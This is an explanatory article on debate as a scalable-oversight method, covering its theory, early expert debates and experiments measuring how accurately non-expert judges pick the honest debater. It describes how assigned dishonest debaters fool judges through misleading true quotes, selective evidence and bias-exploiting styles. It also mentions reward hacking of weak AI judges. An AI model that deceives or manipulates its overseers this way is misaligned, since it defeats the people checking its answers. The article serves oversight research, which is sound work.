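# Debate as a method of AI oversight: how limits on sources and finished transcripts affect the accuracy of non-expert judges

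## What is debate as oversight, and how is a judge's accuracy measured?

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right, and training rewards the system that the judge picks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Researchers have since run debates with people and with language models in every role, and have begun to train models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained through debate exploited the errors of a weaker AI judge less than a model trained without an opponent did.

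The need for such methods comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

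Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. Debate is for harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. One debater has to point out the flaw, and the other has to be able to respond, since the objection may be mistaken.

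### The game and its central claim

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The debate is zero-sum. After training, a user can take the system's opening answer without running a debate, on the theory that training has taught the system to give answers it could defend.

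OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objections until neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind, without the judge surveying every destination or even every consideration about these two. That line is evidence about the arguments left unsaid only if both debaters are good, because a good debater would have taken a better line if there were one.

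The proposal rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies can expect the opponent to expose the lie, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer.

Whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, as those who made it said from the start, and the answer depends heavily on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell described debate as an amplifier. Judges who can follow arguments they could not have invented will reach answers beyond their unaided ability, but those who readily accept bad evidence for what they already believe may end up more wrong than before. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below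 it, though they called this only an intuition.

### How checking one step can settle a long argument

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve different problems. Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that 173 of the numbers from 1 to 1,024 are prime. The true count is 172, but the judge does not want to test a thousand numbers. Alice must therefore split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says 97 and 76. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob knows the real counts and points to the upper half, which has only 75 primes. Alice splits that half, Bob points again, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number. Alice must now claim, for example, that 1,001 is prime.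 The judge divides it by 7 and gets 143, so Bob wins. The judge has checked only ten sums and one number. If Alice had given the true count at the start, Bob could not have won. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty splits.

The general result replaces the human with a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P, and with one adviser who supplies a proof to check, it can answer those in NP. With two debaters and one statement each, Alice wins if she can make a statement x such that no reply y from Bob leads the judge to reject her. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H the judge's verdict. Each further statement adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for all"). If the number of statements may also grow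 polynomially, perfectly played debates settle every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

The judge's share of the work can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other side points to one faulty step. The judge looks only at that step. For a computation of s elementary steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. About 20 of those bits serve only to locate the step.

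All of this assumes that Bob can find the error. The original theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, but a realistic dishonest debater may build an argument whose flaw the honest one cannot locate. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution for arguments that do not depend on every detail. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of the papers. If Bob picks one at random from her two thirds, he has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of finding one she lied about, and repeating this a few times will very probably catch her. If Alice had instead claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn her majority,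 and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the paper's proposed rules, Bob can win by showing that her case is that fragile.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Most of the theory shows that the honest side has a winning strategy, but not that a system in training will find it. They also think an AI's advantage over people probably lies in what it has learned about the world rather than in solving problems of PSPACE difficulty. Their model allows for judges who make mistakes. On some problems in it, a learner with a faultless judge makes at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. Irving and colleagues had themselves offered the complexity results only as analogies. Experiments are needed to establish how often real judges get the last step right.

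### The standard experiment

An experimenter needs a question whose answer the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The question has two candidate answers, one of them correct. The honest debater has to defend the correct answer, and the dishonest debater has to defend the other. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, and random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

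Assigning the sides departs from the original game, but Irving and colleagues did it in their first test, in which debaters revealed single pixels of an image. They also recommended it for human debaters, who may be inclined to tell the truth even when lying would help them win. Assigning sides also makes the result easier to interpret, because an honest debater who beats every liar has shown that honesty is the winning strategy.

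The harder problem in 2018 was finding debaters more capable than the judge, because no AI system could yet argue well in ordinary language. One solution was to use human experts. In informal debates in 2018 and 2019, OpenAI researchers had experts argue technical questions before lay judges, who had no expertise in the subject. Another solution was to give the debaters a source that the judge could not see, so that a gap in knowledge stood in for a gap in intelligence.

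Michael and colleagues built a hidden-text experiment of this kind. Their debaters read a science-fiction story and argued over a comprehension question about it before a judge who had not read it. General knowledge hardly helped because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted these verified quotes so that the judge knew they were word for word. The judge finished by stating a probability for each answer, and the score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct one, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge lost about 0.15 points for putting 90% on the right answer and about 3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one. Unlike plain accuracy, this score therefore penalized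 overconfidence.

Hiding a text from the judge is a rather artificial handicap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that future AI systems will also reason better than their judges, so they added mathematics, coding and logic questions on which a weaker model judged stronger ones and all the models saw the same material. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hid no text, and recruited people to judge AI debates about scientific and technological developments that most of the public has never heard of.

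### What to compare the judge with

A judge who scores 80% after a debate might have scored as well without it. The simplest way to check is to ask the questions without a debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, ten points above guessing, without reading any arguments. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer just before the debate. In their main human experiment, 41.3% of those first answers were right, so a score of 50% after the debate would be an improvement.

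In the opposite condition, the judge gets the full source. This gives a rough ceiling on accuracy and distinguishes debates that failed to bring out the evidence from questions that people get wrong even with the evidence. Khan and colleagues took this figure from earlier readers of the same collection of stories, who had answered 89% of its hard questions correctly. The condition doesn't apply to tasks such as logic puzzles, where the judge already sees everything.

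When the story is hidden from the judge, almost any informative help should raise the judge's accuracy, and a debate supplies quotations from the story, so outperforming a judge with no help is an easy test for debate to pass. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions before deciding. They doubled the adviser's word and quotation limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. The adviser has no opponent and defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training from human feedback, in which a persuasive system is sometimes wrong and nobody contradicts it.

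If an adviser is right on 50 of 100 questions, a judge who always believes the adviser also gets 50 right. Better arguments cannot help this judge, because the adviser argues for wrong answers as often as right ones. More generally, if the judge believes a correct adviser with frequency c and a wrong one with frequency w, accuracy is ½ + (c − w)/2, so only the difference between c and w matters. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as their AI consultants became more persuasive. In a debate, the judge cannot believe both sides, since accepting one means rejecting the other.

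Real advisers, however, are not wrong half the time. In open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen itself, Kenton and colleagues found that this answer was correct for 88% of the questions based on a source text. The table applies that figure to three imaginary judges.

| Believes a correct adviser | Believes a wrong adviser | Accuracy if the adviser is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the adviser is right 88% of the time |
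|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 40% | 75% | 86.4% |

In the last column, the judge who checks nothing scores higher than the one who catches most of the wrong answers. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) likewise object to using judge accuracy as the measure, because a judge who always trusts the AI can score very well while providing no oversight. They would instead measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

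Fixing the adviser's error rate at half avoids that problem but makes consultancy easy to beat, since a judge who always hears both sides should do better than one who half the time hears only the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues' judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but they concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They would consider it much stronger evidence if debate clearly beat the judge working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, add that the half-wrong design cannot show what happens when judges know that the adviser is usually right and are tempted to defer. In their first study, the AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants were told that it was correct most of the time but not always.

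Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the adviser choose its own answer. They score the judge separately on "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts and average the two scores, so a judge who approves everything doesn't score well just because most answers are right. Plain accuracy still works for debates with two answers and assigned sides, if it is reported alongside the judge's starting accuracy.

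The rules of the debate can also affect the judge's accuracy. Experiments differ in what debaters may cite, how the judge follows the debate, and what the transcript reveals besides the argument. Michael and colleagues supplied verified quotes, and their judges questioned the debaters and decided when to stop. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debaters had no shared text to quote from, and judges read a finished transcript, a written debate completed before the judge sees it. Michael and colleagues also noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so their software held back each round's speeches until both were in, to prevent judges from using response times to identify the dishonest debater.

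## What happened when experts first debated technical questions before laypeople?

People at OpenAI informally held the earliest expert debates of this kind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes two, both on theoretical computer science. In each, one expert defended the answer that experts accept and another expert lied. The layperson in the first debate believed the liar, but every judge in the later one believed the honest debater. Several things changed between the two debates, so it is hard to tell which changes helped.

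### What makes a good test question

Irving and Askell wanted such experiments to establish whether the winning strategy is honest for a given judge and kind of question. They stressed winning since, with debaters picked at random, honesty might win only because nobody had practised lying. They also listed nine things to look for in a test question, two of them optional.

The experimenters have to know the true answer to a question so they can score the judge. The false answer has to be plausible, because otherwise the honest debater wins however poor the judge is. The debaters have to know more than the judge. A full proof of the answer has to be too long for the debate, because otherwise a debater could write it out and skip the back-and-forth. The judge also needs some facts to check, either by recognizing them as true or by looking them up. Irving and Askell's counterexample is a coin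 flip that only the two debaters have seen. If one says heads and the other says tails, the judge can't tell who is right.

There should be no tells, such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to construct a lie, because a person who lies badly may lose for reasons that would not apply to an AI. There must also be enough questions, judges and debaters for the results to reach statistical significance. Questions that test a particular bias, such as racial bias, are optional, as are realistic questions that people might one day ask an AI.

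Some of these requirements conflict. The question must be easy enough for the experimenters to be sure of the answer but hard enough for a lie to sound reasonable. Experts can argue realistic questions, but experts are scarce, and those outside law, politics and philosophy may have practised only telling the truth. If the honest debater wins because the other is bad at lying, the result is misleading, because a trained AI may have no trouble lying. Irving and Askell also relaxed the requirement for a known answer. They accepted any answer that the two debaters, or their field, agreed on, and called this "only approximate truth."

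### P and BPP: a misreading that nobody corrected

The earlier debate asked whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. BPP contains those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can flip coins and is allowed a small chance of error on any input. The question is therefore whether some problems can be solved quickly only with randomness.

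Randomness does seem to help with checking whether a complicated algebraic expression always equals zero. Multiplying out (x + 1)(x − 1) − x² + 1 shows that it does, but larger expressions can have far too many terms to multiply out. A randomized algorithm plugs in random numbers instead. An expression of degree 10 in one variable that is not always zero can equal zero for at most ten values of x. If the algorithm picks x at random from 1 to 1,000, it therefore has at most a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that such an expression is always zero, and three independent tries reduce that to at most one in a million. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, note that the best known methods without randomness take exponential time on general expressions of this kind. Most computer scientists nevertheless think that a fast one exists, and that P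 and BPP are equal.

Each side could cite a short extract from a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, as long as the page did not settle the question. The debaters wrote out the whole debate with little input from a layperson, so that their manner would not reveal who was lying. Irving and Askell then gave the finished text to several other laypeople.

The layperson who was present misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to do. Irving and Askell do not record what the misunderstanding was. A newcomer could misread a question about whether two classes are *probably* equal in several ways, since it is about what experts expect and not about what anyone has proved. Irving and Askell also do not give the verdicts of the later readers, but they write that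 "even" the layperson present chose wrongly, which suggests that the readers did no better. Those readers had the same uncorrected text and no way to ask about it.

### Quantum computers and satisfiability

In the later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The task in a SAT problem is to decide whether any setting of the inputs to a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates makes the output true. A circuit with N inputs has 2^N settings, which for N = 100 is about 10^30.

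Red, the dishonest debater, said that a quantum computer needs only about N² operations to solve SAT because of Shor's algorithm. Shor's algorithm is a famous method for factoring whole numbers, but it does not solve SAT. Blue, the honest debater, said that nobody has proved the answer but that the time probably grows like 2^(cN), with c below 1/2 and probably above about 1/10. Both debaters knew quantum computing and held the same beliefs about the question.

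Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and had to quote it truthfully. Pages about the difficulty of SAT for quantum computers were off limits. Everything else that either debater said could be a lie. The limit was 3,000 words, and neither side could take back a move. In a previous debate, the debaters could rewind in search of the best transcript, and it took many hours.

Several other people then read the completed transcript, to check that the first judge had not just relied on the debaters' facial expressions. They had 15 to 20 minutes to look at the question and the two answers, note how confident they were, read the debate and decide who was telling the truth. The transcript included the Wikipedia sentence, but they were told not to follow the link. All the judges picked Blue.

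The first judge began by asking what a SAT instance is, what N² and 2^(cN) stand for, and whether the algorithm has to be fast on every instance or only on average. Questions like these might have exposed the misreading in the P and BPP debate, but the answers were not always good. In reply to one question, the judge heard that for N = 100, N² is 10,000 and 2^(cN) is too big to write. That is fair if c is 1/2, which gives about 10^15. But nobody pointed out that if c is 1/10, the bottom of Blue's range, 2^(cN) is only 1,024, so the supposedly slow method is faster until N gets larger.

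Blue made a worse mistake about the black-box model, in which an algorithm can try settings on the circuit but can't look inside it. Grover's algorithm, a quantum method, needs about 2^(N/2) steps in this model, and there is a proof that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. Blue first gave the figure as 2^N. Red corrected it, but also lied that Shor's algorithm takes only N² steps. A layperson following the exchange might well have trusted Red more.

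The debaters let the judge choose whether to discuss Red's algorithm or the proof about Grover's, and the judge chose Red's algorithm. When Blue and the judge doubted that it could work, Red answered that ordinary intuitions are extremely unreliable in quantum physics. The judge replied that if Red had a compelling argument, Red would be expected to offer something stronger. The Alaska and Bali example relies on the same inference, which is rather sophisticated for a lay judge.

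### The decisive exchange

A quantum computer's state gives every possible setting of the inputs a number called an amplitude. When someone measures the state, the probability of finding a particular setting is the square of its amplitude. The squares must therefore add up to 1.

Red's algorithm starts with all its amplitude on the setting where every input is zero. It lets the state drift towards other settings while constantly checking that the state is either all zeros or a solution. Quantum systems under frequent observation do tend to stay where they are, and Red used this "watched pot" effect to argue that the state would never drift into a wrong setting. If the only solution is all ones, only the amplitudes for all zeros and all ones matter.

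Blue and Red disagreed about how the amplitude on the solution grows. Blue said that each step adds a tiny amount, while Red said that each step multiplies the amplitude by slightly more than 1. If N = 100 and the amplitude starts at 2^−100, adding another 2^−100 at each step would take about 10^30 steps to reach 1. Growth of 1% per step would take about 7,000 steps, which is in line with Red's claim of N².

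Blue asked Red to write down the operation as a matrix, the table of numbers that defines a quantum step. Red said it was too big to write down, and they argued until the judge complained of "a lot going on here that's over my head" and asked for a simple claim or piece of evidence that could settle the dispute. Red eventually gave a rule in words, saying that each step increases the amplitude on the solution by a small fraction of itself and decreases the amplitude on the all-zeros state by the same amount.

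Here Blue used the Wikipedia sentence, which came from the article on unitarity, the principle that the probabilities of all possible outcomes of a quantum process must add up to 1. Blue argued that Red's rule contradicts physics because the rule preserves the sum of the amplitudes, while physics preserves the sum of their squares. The argument was wrong as stated. Red correctly replied that an operation can preserve both sums. For example, swapping the two amplitudes does so.

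Blue then worked out what one step of the rule would do. If the amplitude on the solution is 0.1, the amplitude on all zeros must be √0.99, or about 0.995, so that the squares add up to 1. With a small fraction of 0.01, one step changes the amplitude on the solution to 0.101 and, in Blue's formula, the amplitude on all zeros to about 0.996. The squares, which are the probabilities, are then about 0.0102 and 0.9920. They add up to about 1.0022, which is impossible because probabilities can't total more than 100%.

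Blue's formula contains a sign error. Red's rule subtracts amplitude from all zeros, but Blue added it. With the correct sign, the amplitude on all zeros falls to about 0.994 and the total is about 0.9982. The total still isn't 1, so Blue's objection stands, but neither debater noticed the error in the equation that decided the debate.

In the last exchange, Red said that the algorithm measures the state after each step and rescales the amplitudes so that their squares add up to 1 again. Blue answered that the laws of physics have to hold before the measurement too. The debate then reached its limit and ended.

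The judge could rely on the quoted sentence and could in principle do the arithmetic, but had to either trust Blue on whether a measurement can excuse the broken step or infer the answer from which debater seemed evasive. Still, the debate nearly reduced the judge's task to checking a single step, as in the prime-counting example, partly because the judge asked for this.

### How much two debates can tell us

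| | P and BPP | Quantum SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judge during the debate | Barely involved | Asked questions throughout |
| What debaters could cite | A snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia | One sentence each from Wikipedia |
| Pages off limits | Any that directly answered the question | Any on the difficulty of SAT for quantum computers |
| Verdict | The layperson present picked the liar | All judges picked the honest debater |

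Irving and Askell say they fixed the problem by letting the judge ask questions, which is plausible given how the P and BPP debate went wrong. But the topic and the rule on sources changed at the same time. SAT may have been an easier subject, or Red may have chosen a bad lie. Red committed to a specific algorithm, which gave Blue something definite to attack, and a vaguer lie might have lasted longer.

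The agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Irving and Askell don't say how many readers there were, but suppose there were five. If they had guessed independently, all five would have been right only one time in 32. But they read the same transcript, and an argument that convinces one reader is likely to convince the next. If Red had caught Blue's sign error and emphasized it, all five might have been wrong. The sample for measuring judge accuracy is therefore two debates, one lost and one won, and a judge tossing a coin would get that result half the time.

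The readers also saw the first judge's remarks. At one point the judge said they did not believe Red's assurance that the calculation would work, which showed readers which way the judge was leaning. If Red's facial expression had prompted that remark, readers would have received the cue indirectly through the transcript. Irving and Askell acknowledge that the judge's involvement made the check far from perfect. Some readers had probably read an earlier debate transcript, since the questionnaire asked how this debate compared with the previous one they had seen. Some may also have favoured Blue from the start. The questionnaire asked for readers' confidence before and after the debate, but Irving and Askell did not publish the answers.

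Irving and Askell published the transcript, along with a pruned version that leaves out the tangents, to show what a debate between experts might look like, not as real data. Still, even one case shows that a simple misreading can last through an entire debate between people who know the answer. Finding out how often this happens, and whether a judge who asks questions prevents it, would take experiments that change one thing at a time.

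### Are the expert answers still right?

Neither question had a proved answer, so the "correct" verdict was whatever experts believed at the time. Such beliefs can change, as they already had for P and BPP. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), John Gill, who first defined BPP, conjectured that it was larger than P, and evidence for this view was growing at the time. An experimenter in those years might well have given the honest role to the debater arguing that BPP is larger. Opinion shifted largely because of a 1997 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson, which shows that P equals BPP if some problems solvable in exponential time require circuits of exponential size. Most researchers find that condition easy to believe, so they accept the conclusion too, though reluctantly.

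Whether P equals BPP is still an open question in late 2026. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a closely related claim, that randomness gives no extra power to algorithms with very little memory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed the result in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Most experts would have expected this result, but it doesn't settle whether P equals BPP. The honest side's answer, that the two classes are probably equal, remains the standard view.

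Blue's answer on SAT has proved less accurate. Blue told the judge that, in the majority view, no classical method is significantly faster than trying all 2^N settings. A weaker version of this belief, the exponential time hypothesis, was that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cN) steps for some positive constant c. In 3-SAT, the circuit is a list of simple conditions on three variables each. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as 2 to a power on the order of N log log N / √(log N). For any positive c, this is smaller than 2^(cN) once N is large enough. A quantum computer can run any classical algorithm, so Blue's estimate was wrong for 3-SAT.

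The debate, however, defined SAT in terms of circuits and counted only their inputs. The usual method of turning a circuit into a 3-SAT problem adds a new variable for every gate. If a circuit has five gates per input, the new algorithm still beats 2^(cN). If it has N² gates, the 3-SAT problem has about N² variables, and the new algorithm's guarantee is worse than trying all the settings of the inputs. So Blue's estimate is false for small circuits and remains open for large ones. Nothing has changed in practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

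None of this makes Red right, since the new running time is still far above N². Whether any classical algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time is the P versus NP question. In late November, Fortnow described it as "far out of reach for man or machine" in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Most experts still expect the answer to be no. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the refutation had lowered his confidence in this from 97% to 95%, and that a proof of a related conjecture had since raised it to 96%. In the pruned transcript, Blue opens by answering only that Red's algorithm does not exist, which has held up better than the estimate.

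In a sense, the judges' verdict also never depended on expert opinion. Red had claimed that the algorithm worked in the black-box model, where a proof rules out anything much faster than 2^(N/2). The new 3-SAT algorithms don't contradict that proof, because they read the formula instead of treating it as a black box. Blue had mentioned the proof, but the judge chose to discuss the algorithm.

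## What can a judge check when sources are limited?

The judge of the quantum debate could rely on one quoted sentence from Wikipedia and on arithmetic. For everything else, the judge had only the experts' conflicting claims. A judge with nothing to rely on can only guess, as with the coin flip that only the debaters have seen. If the coin had landed the other way, the honest debater and the liar would have swapped roles and could have produced the same transcript, so even a clever judge can't tell from it how the coin landed.

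Most subjects give a judge more to check than a coin flip does. The parts of a story or a proof have to fit together and fit what the judge already knows, so a judge can catch a liar in a contradiction. But a good liar's account may be consistent too. Irving and colleagues therefore wrote that when debaters reveal parts of a source to the judge, debate works only if what they reveal "cannot be a lie."

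At the other extreme, a judge who can see the whole source may not need the debate. Samuel Bowman, who worked on the hidden-text experiments at New York University and Anthropic, makes this point in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. If debaters quote from a story in every turn and the debate runs long enough, they end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can read it and ignore the arguments. The stories are about 7,000 tokens long, or very roughly 28,000 characters, so quoting one in full would take about 56 rounds at 250 characters per debater per round. Debate is intended for sources too big for the judge to examine. Irving and colleagues give the examples of a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky and the whole internet.

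Experimenters have tried several rules between these extremes.

| Rule | What the judge can rely on | What a liar can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters reveal a pixel of a hidden image | The pixel really has that colour | Choose pixels that suggest the wrong picture |
| Debaters quote a permitted sentence from an outside page | The sentence is on the page, and nobody wrote the page for this debate | Misapply the sentence, or lie about whatever it doesn't cover |
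| Debaters quote a hidden text and software checks the wording | The words occur in the text | Leave out the context, or quote something irrelevant |
| The judge puts a few claims to a fact-checker | The answers, as far as the fact-checker is reliable | Make true claims that don't bear on the question |

Under Bowman's own, broader standard, debaters should back every factual claim with evidence suited to the task, such as a link to a scientific paper or code the judge can run. A judge who has not seen a fully satisfactory case should stay at 50%, even if one debater clearly performed better. Many debates would then end without a verdict, which Bowman accepts as long as the verdicts judges do give are right.

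### Debates over pixels

The first experiment used the strictest kind of evidence. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each claimed that it showed a different digit. They took turns revealing pixels, up to four or six in total, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated as more likely.

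Neither debater could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. In one example, the image shows a 5, and the liar claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing. Both debaters were search programs that could consult the judge network while simulating 10,000 continuations before each move, so they played nearly as well as the game allows.

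| Judge accuracy | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not tied to one digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The judge had ten digits to choose from when it was given random pixels, but only two when the liar had to name one. This difference doesn't by itself explain the improvement, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as an honest win only if none of the nine succeeded.

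Making the liar name a digit first made a large difference because it gave the honest debater one specific claim to refute. Without that rule, the liar could change plans as the pixels appeared, and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. In the quantum debate, Red's detailed algorithm similarly gave Blue something specific to refute.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. A 4 may differ from a 9 only by a gap at the top, which the honest debater could not show the judge. Quotations have a similar weakness, because no single passage can show that something never happens in a story.

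The experiment also does not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent, because Irving and colleagues compared debate with random pixels rather than with a single adviser who picks the pixels. The judge was trained on random pixels, so it did not adjust for the debaters choosing pixels for a purpose.

A second game, built for people, uses photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters see the photograph and can say anything about it. They can also draw rectangles to mark the area they mean, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater can reveal only one pixel per game.

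Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent an explanation for that too, and each new lie commits him to further claims about smaller areas. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

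The option to reveal a pixel helps the judge even when nobody uses it. If Alice states the colour of some pixel and Bob knows that she is wrong, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take her statement as true. A single check can therefore support many statements about parts of the image that the judge never sees. Irving and colleagues conclude that debate is limited mainly by its length and by whether the judge can follow it, and that the limit of one pixel is not a serious handicap.

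The honest player usually won when people at OpenAI played the game, but they played it informally. Irving and colleagues also usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie quickly.

### Real quotes that mislead

In text, the closest equivalent to a revealed pixel is a verified quote. Khan and colleagues used software that labelled quotations as verified if they matched the story and unverified if they did not, and told judges to trust only the verified ones. Kenton and colleagues copied this system and also told their AI judges to distrust anything in ordinary quotation marks.

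An exact match guarantees very little about meaning. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain had stolen the map," a debater could quote only the last six words, and the software would verify them. The opponent can quote the rest of the sentence, but only if they notice the omission and have a turn left. Even a full quotation might be untrue within the story, because the character speaking is lying or mistaken.

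Verified quotes still help a great deal. Khan and colleagues ran debates between AI models before an AI judge, with the debaters allowed to use only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes only, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments only, which made it easier for the dishonest side to lie. They still allowed both in their main experiment because a debate made only of quotes is unnatural for a person to read. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

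The likely reason is that a story contains more passages that support the right answer than the wrong one. Irving and colleagues had the same intuition about pixels. But somebody has to find those passages and show them to the judge. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultant often quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

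A strong argument for debate over consultancy is that an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage, but this doesn't always happen. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, and the story often contained a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotes. Some wrong verdicts had both causes.

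Debaters can mislead even if everything they report is true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about who committed the crime in four short detective stories. The debaters were told that they could offer rival interpretations but not invent facts. Each opened by listing, without comment, facts that favoured its side. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side also used a style of argument, such as needless jargon, meant to exploit a bias. The side accusing an innocent suspect used such a style as often as the side accusing the real culprit. The 369 human judges had not read the stories. On average, the style moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

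Debaters who are banned from inventing facts can therefore still sway the judge in other ways. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates in which the style moved at least one AI judge towards the side using it. They also used the same opening speeches in every version of a debate, so the 8.6 points exclude any effect of the selective openings.

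### A few questions to a fact-checker

A judge might do better by checking the debaters' claims independently. In 2026, Joey Marcellino tested this with three fictional worlds, each described on about a page, and 106 questions about them. Each question required combining several facts and had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had the description and debated for three rounds. The judge, which did not have the description, was either another copy of the same model or a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters.

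After reading the finished transcript, the judge could ask whether the text supported particular claims. Another copy of the 70B model, which had the description, was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Marcellino ran three debates on each question, 318 in all, and had the judges decide them under different limits on how many questions they could ask. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

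| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0% | Not tested |

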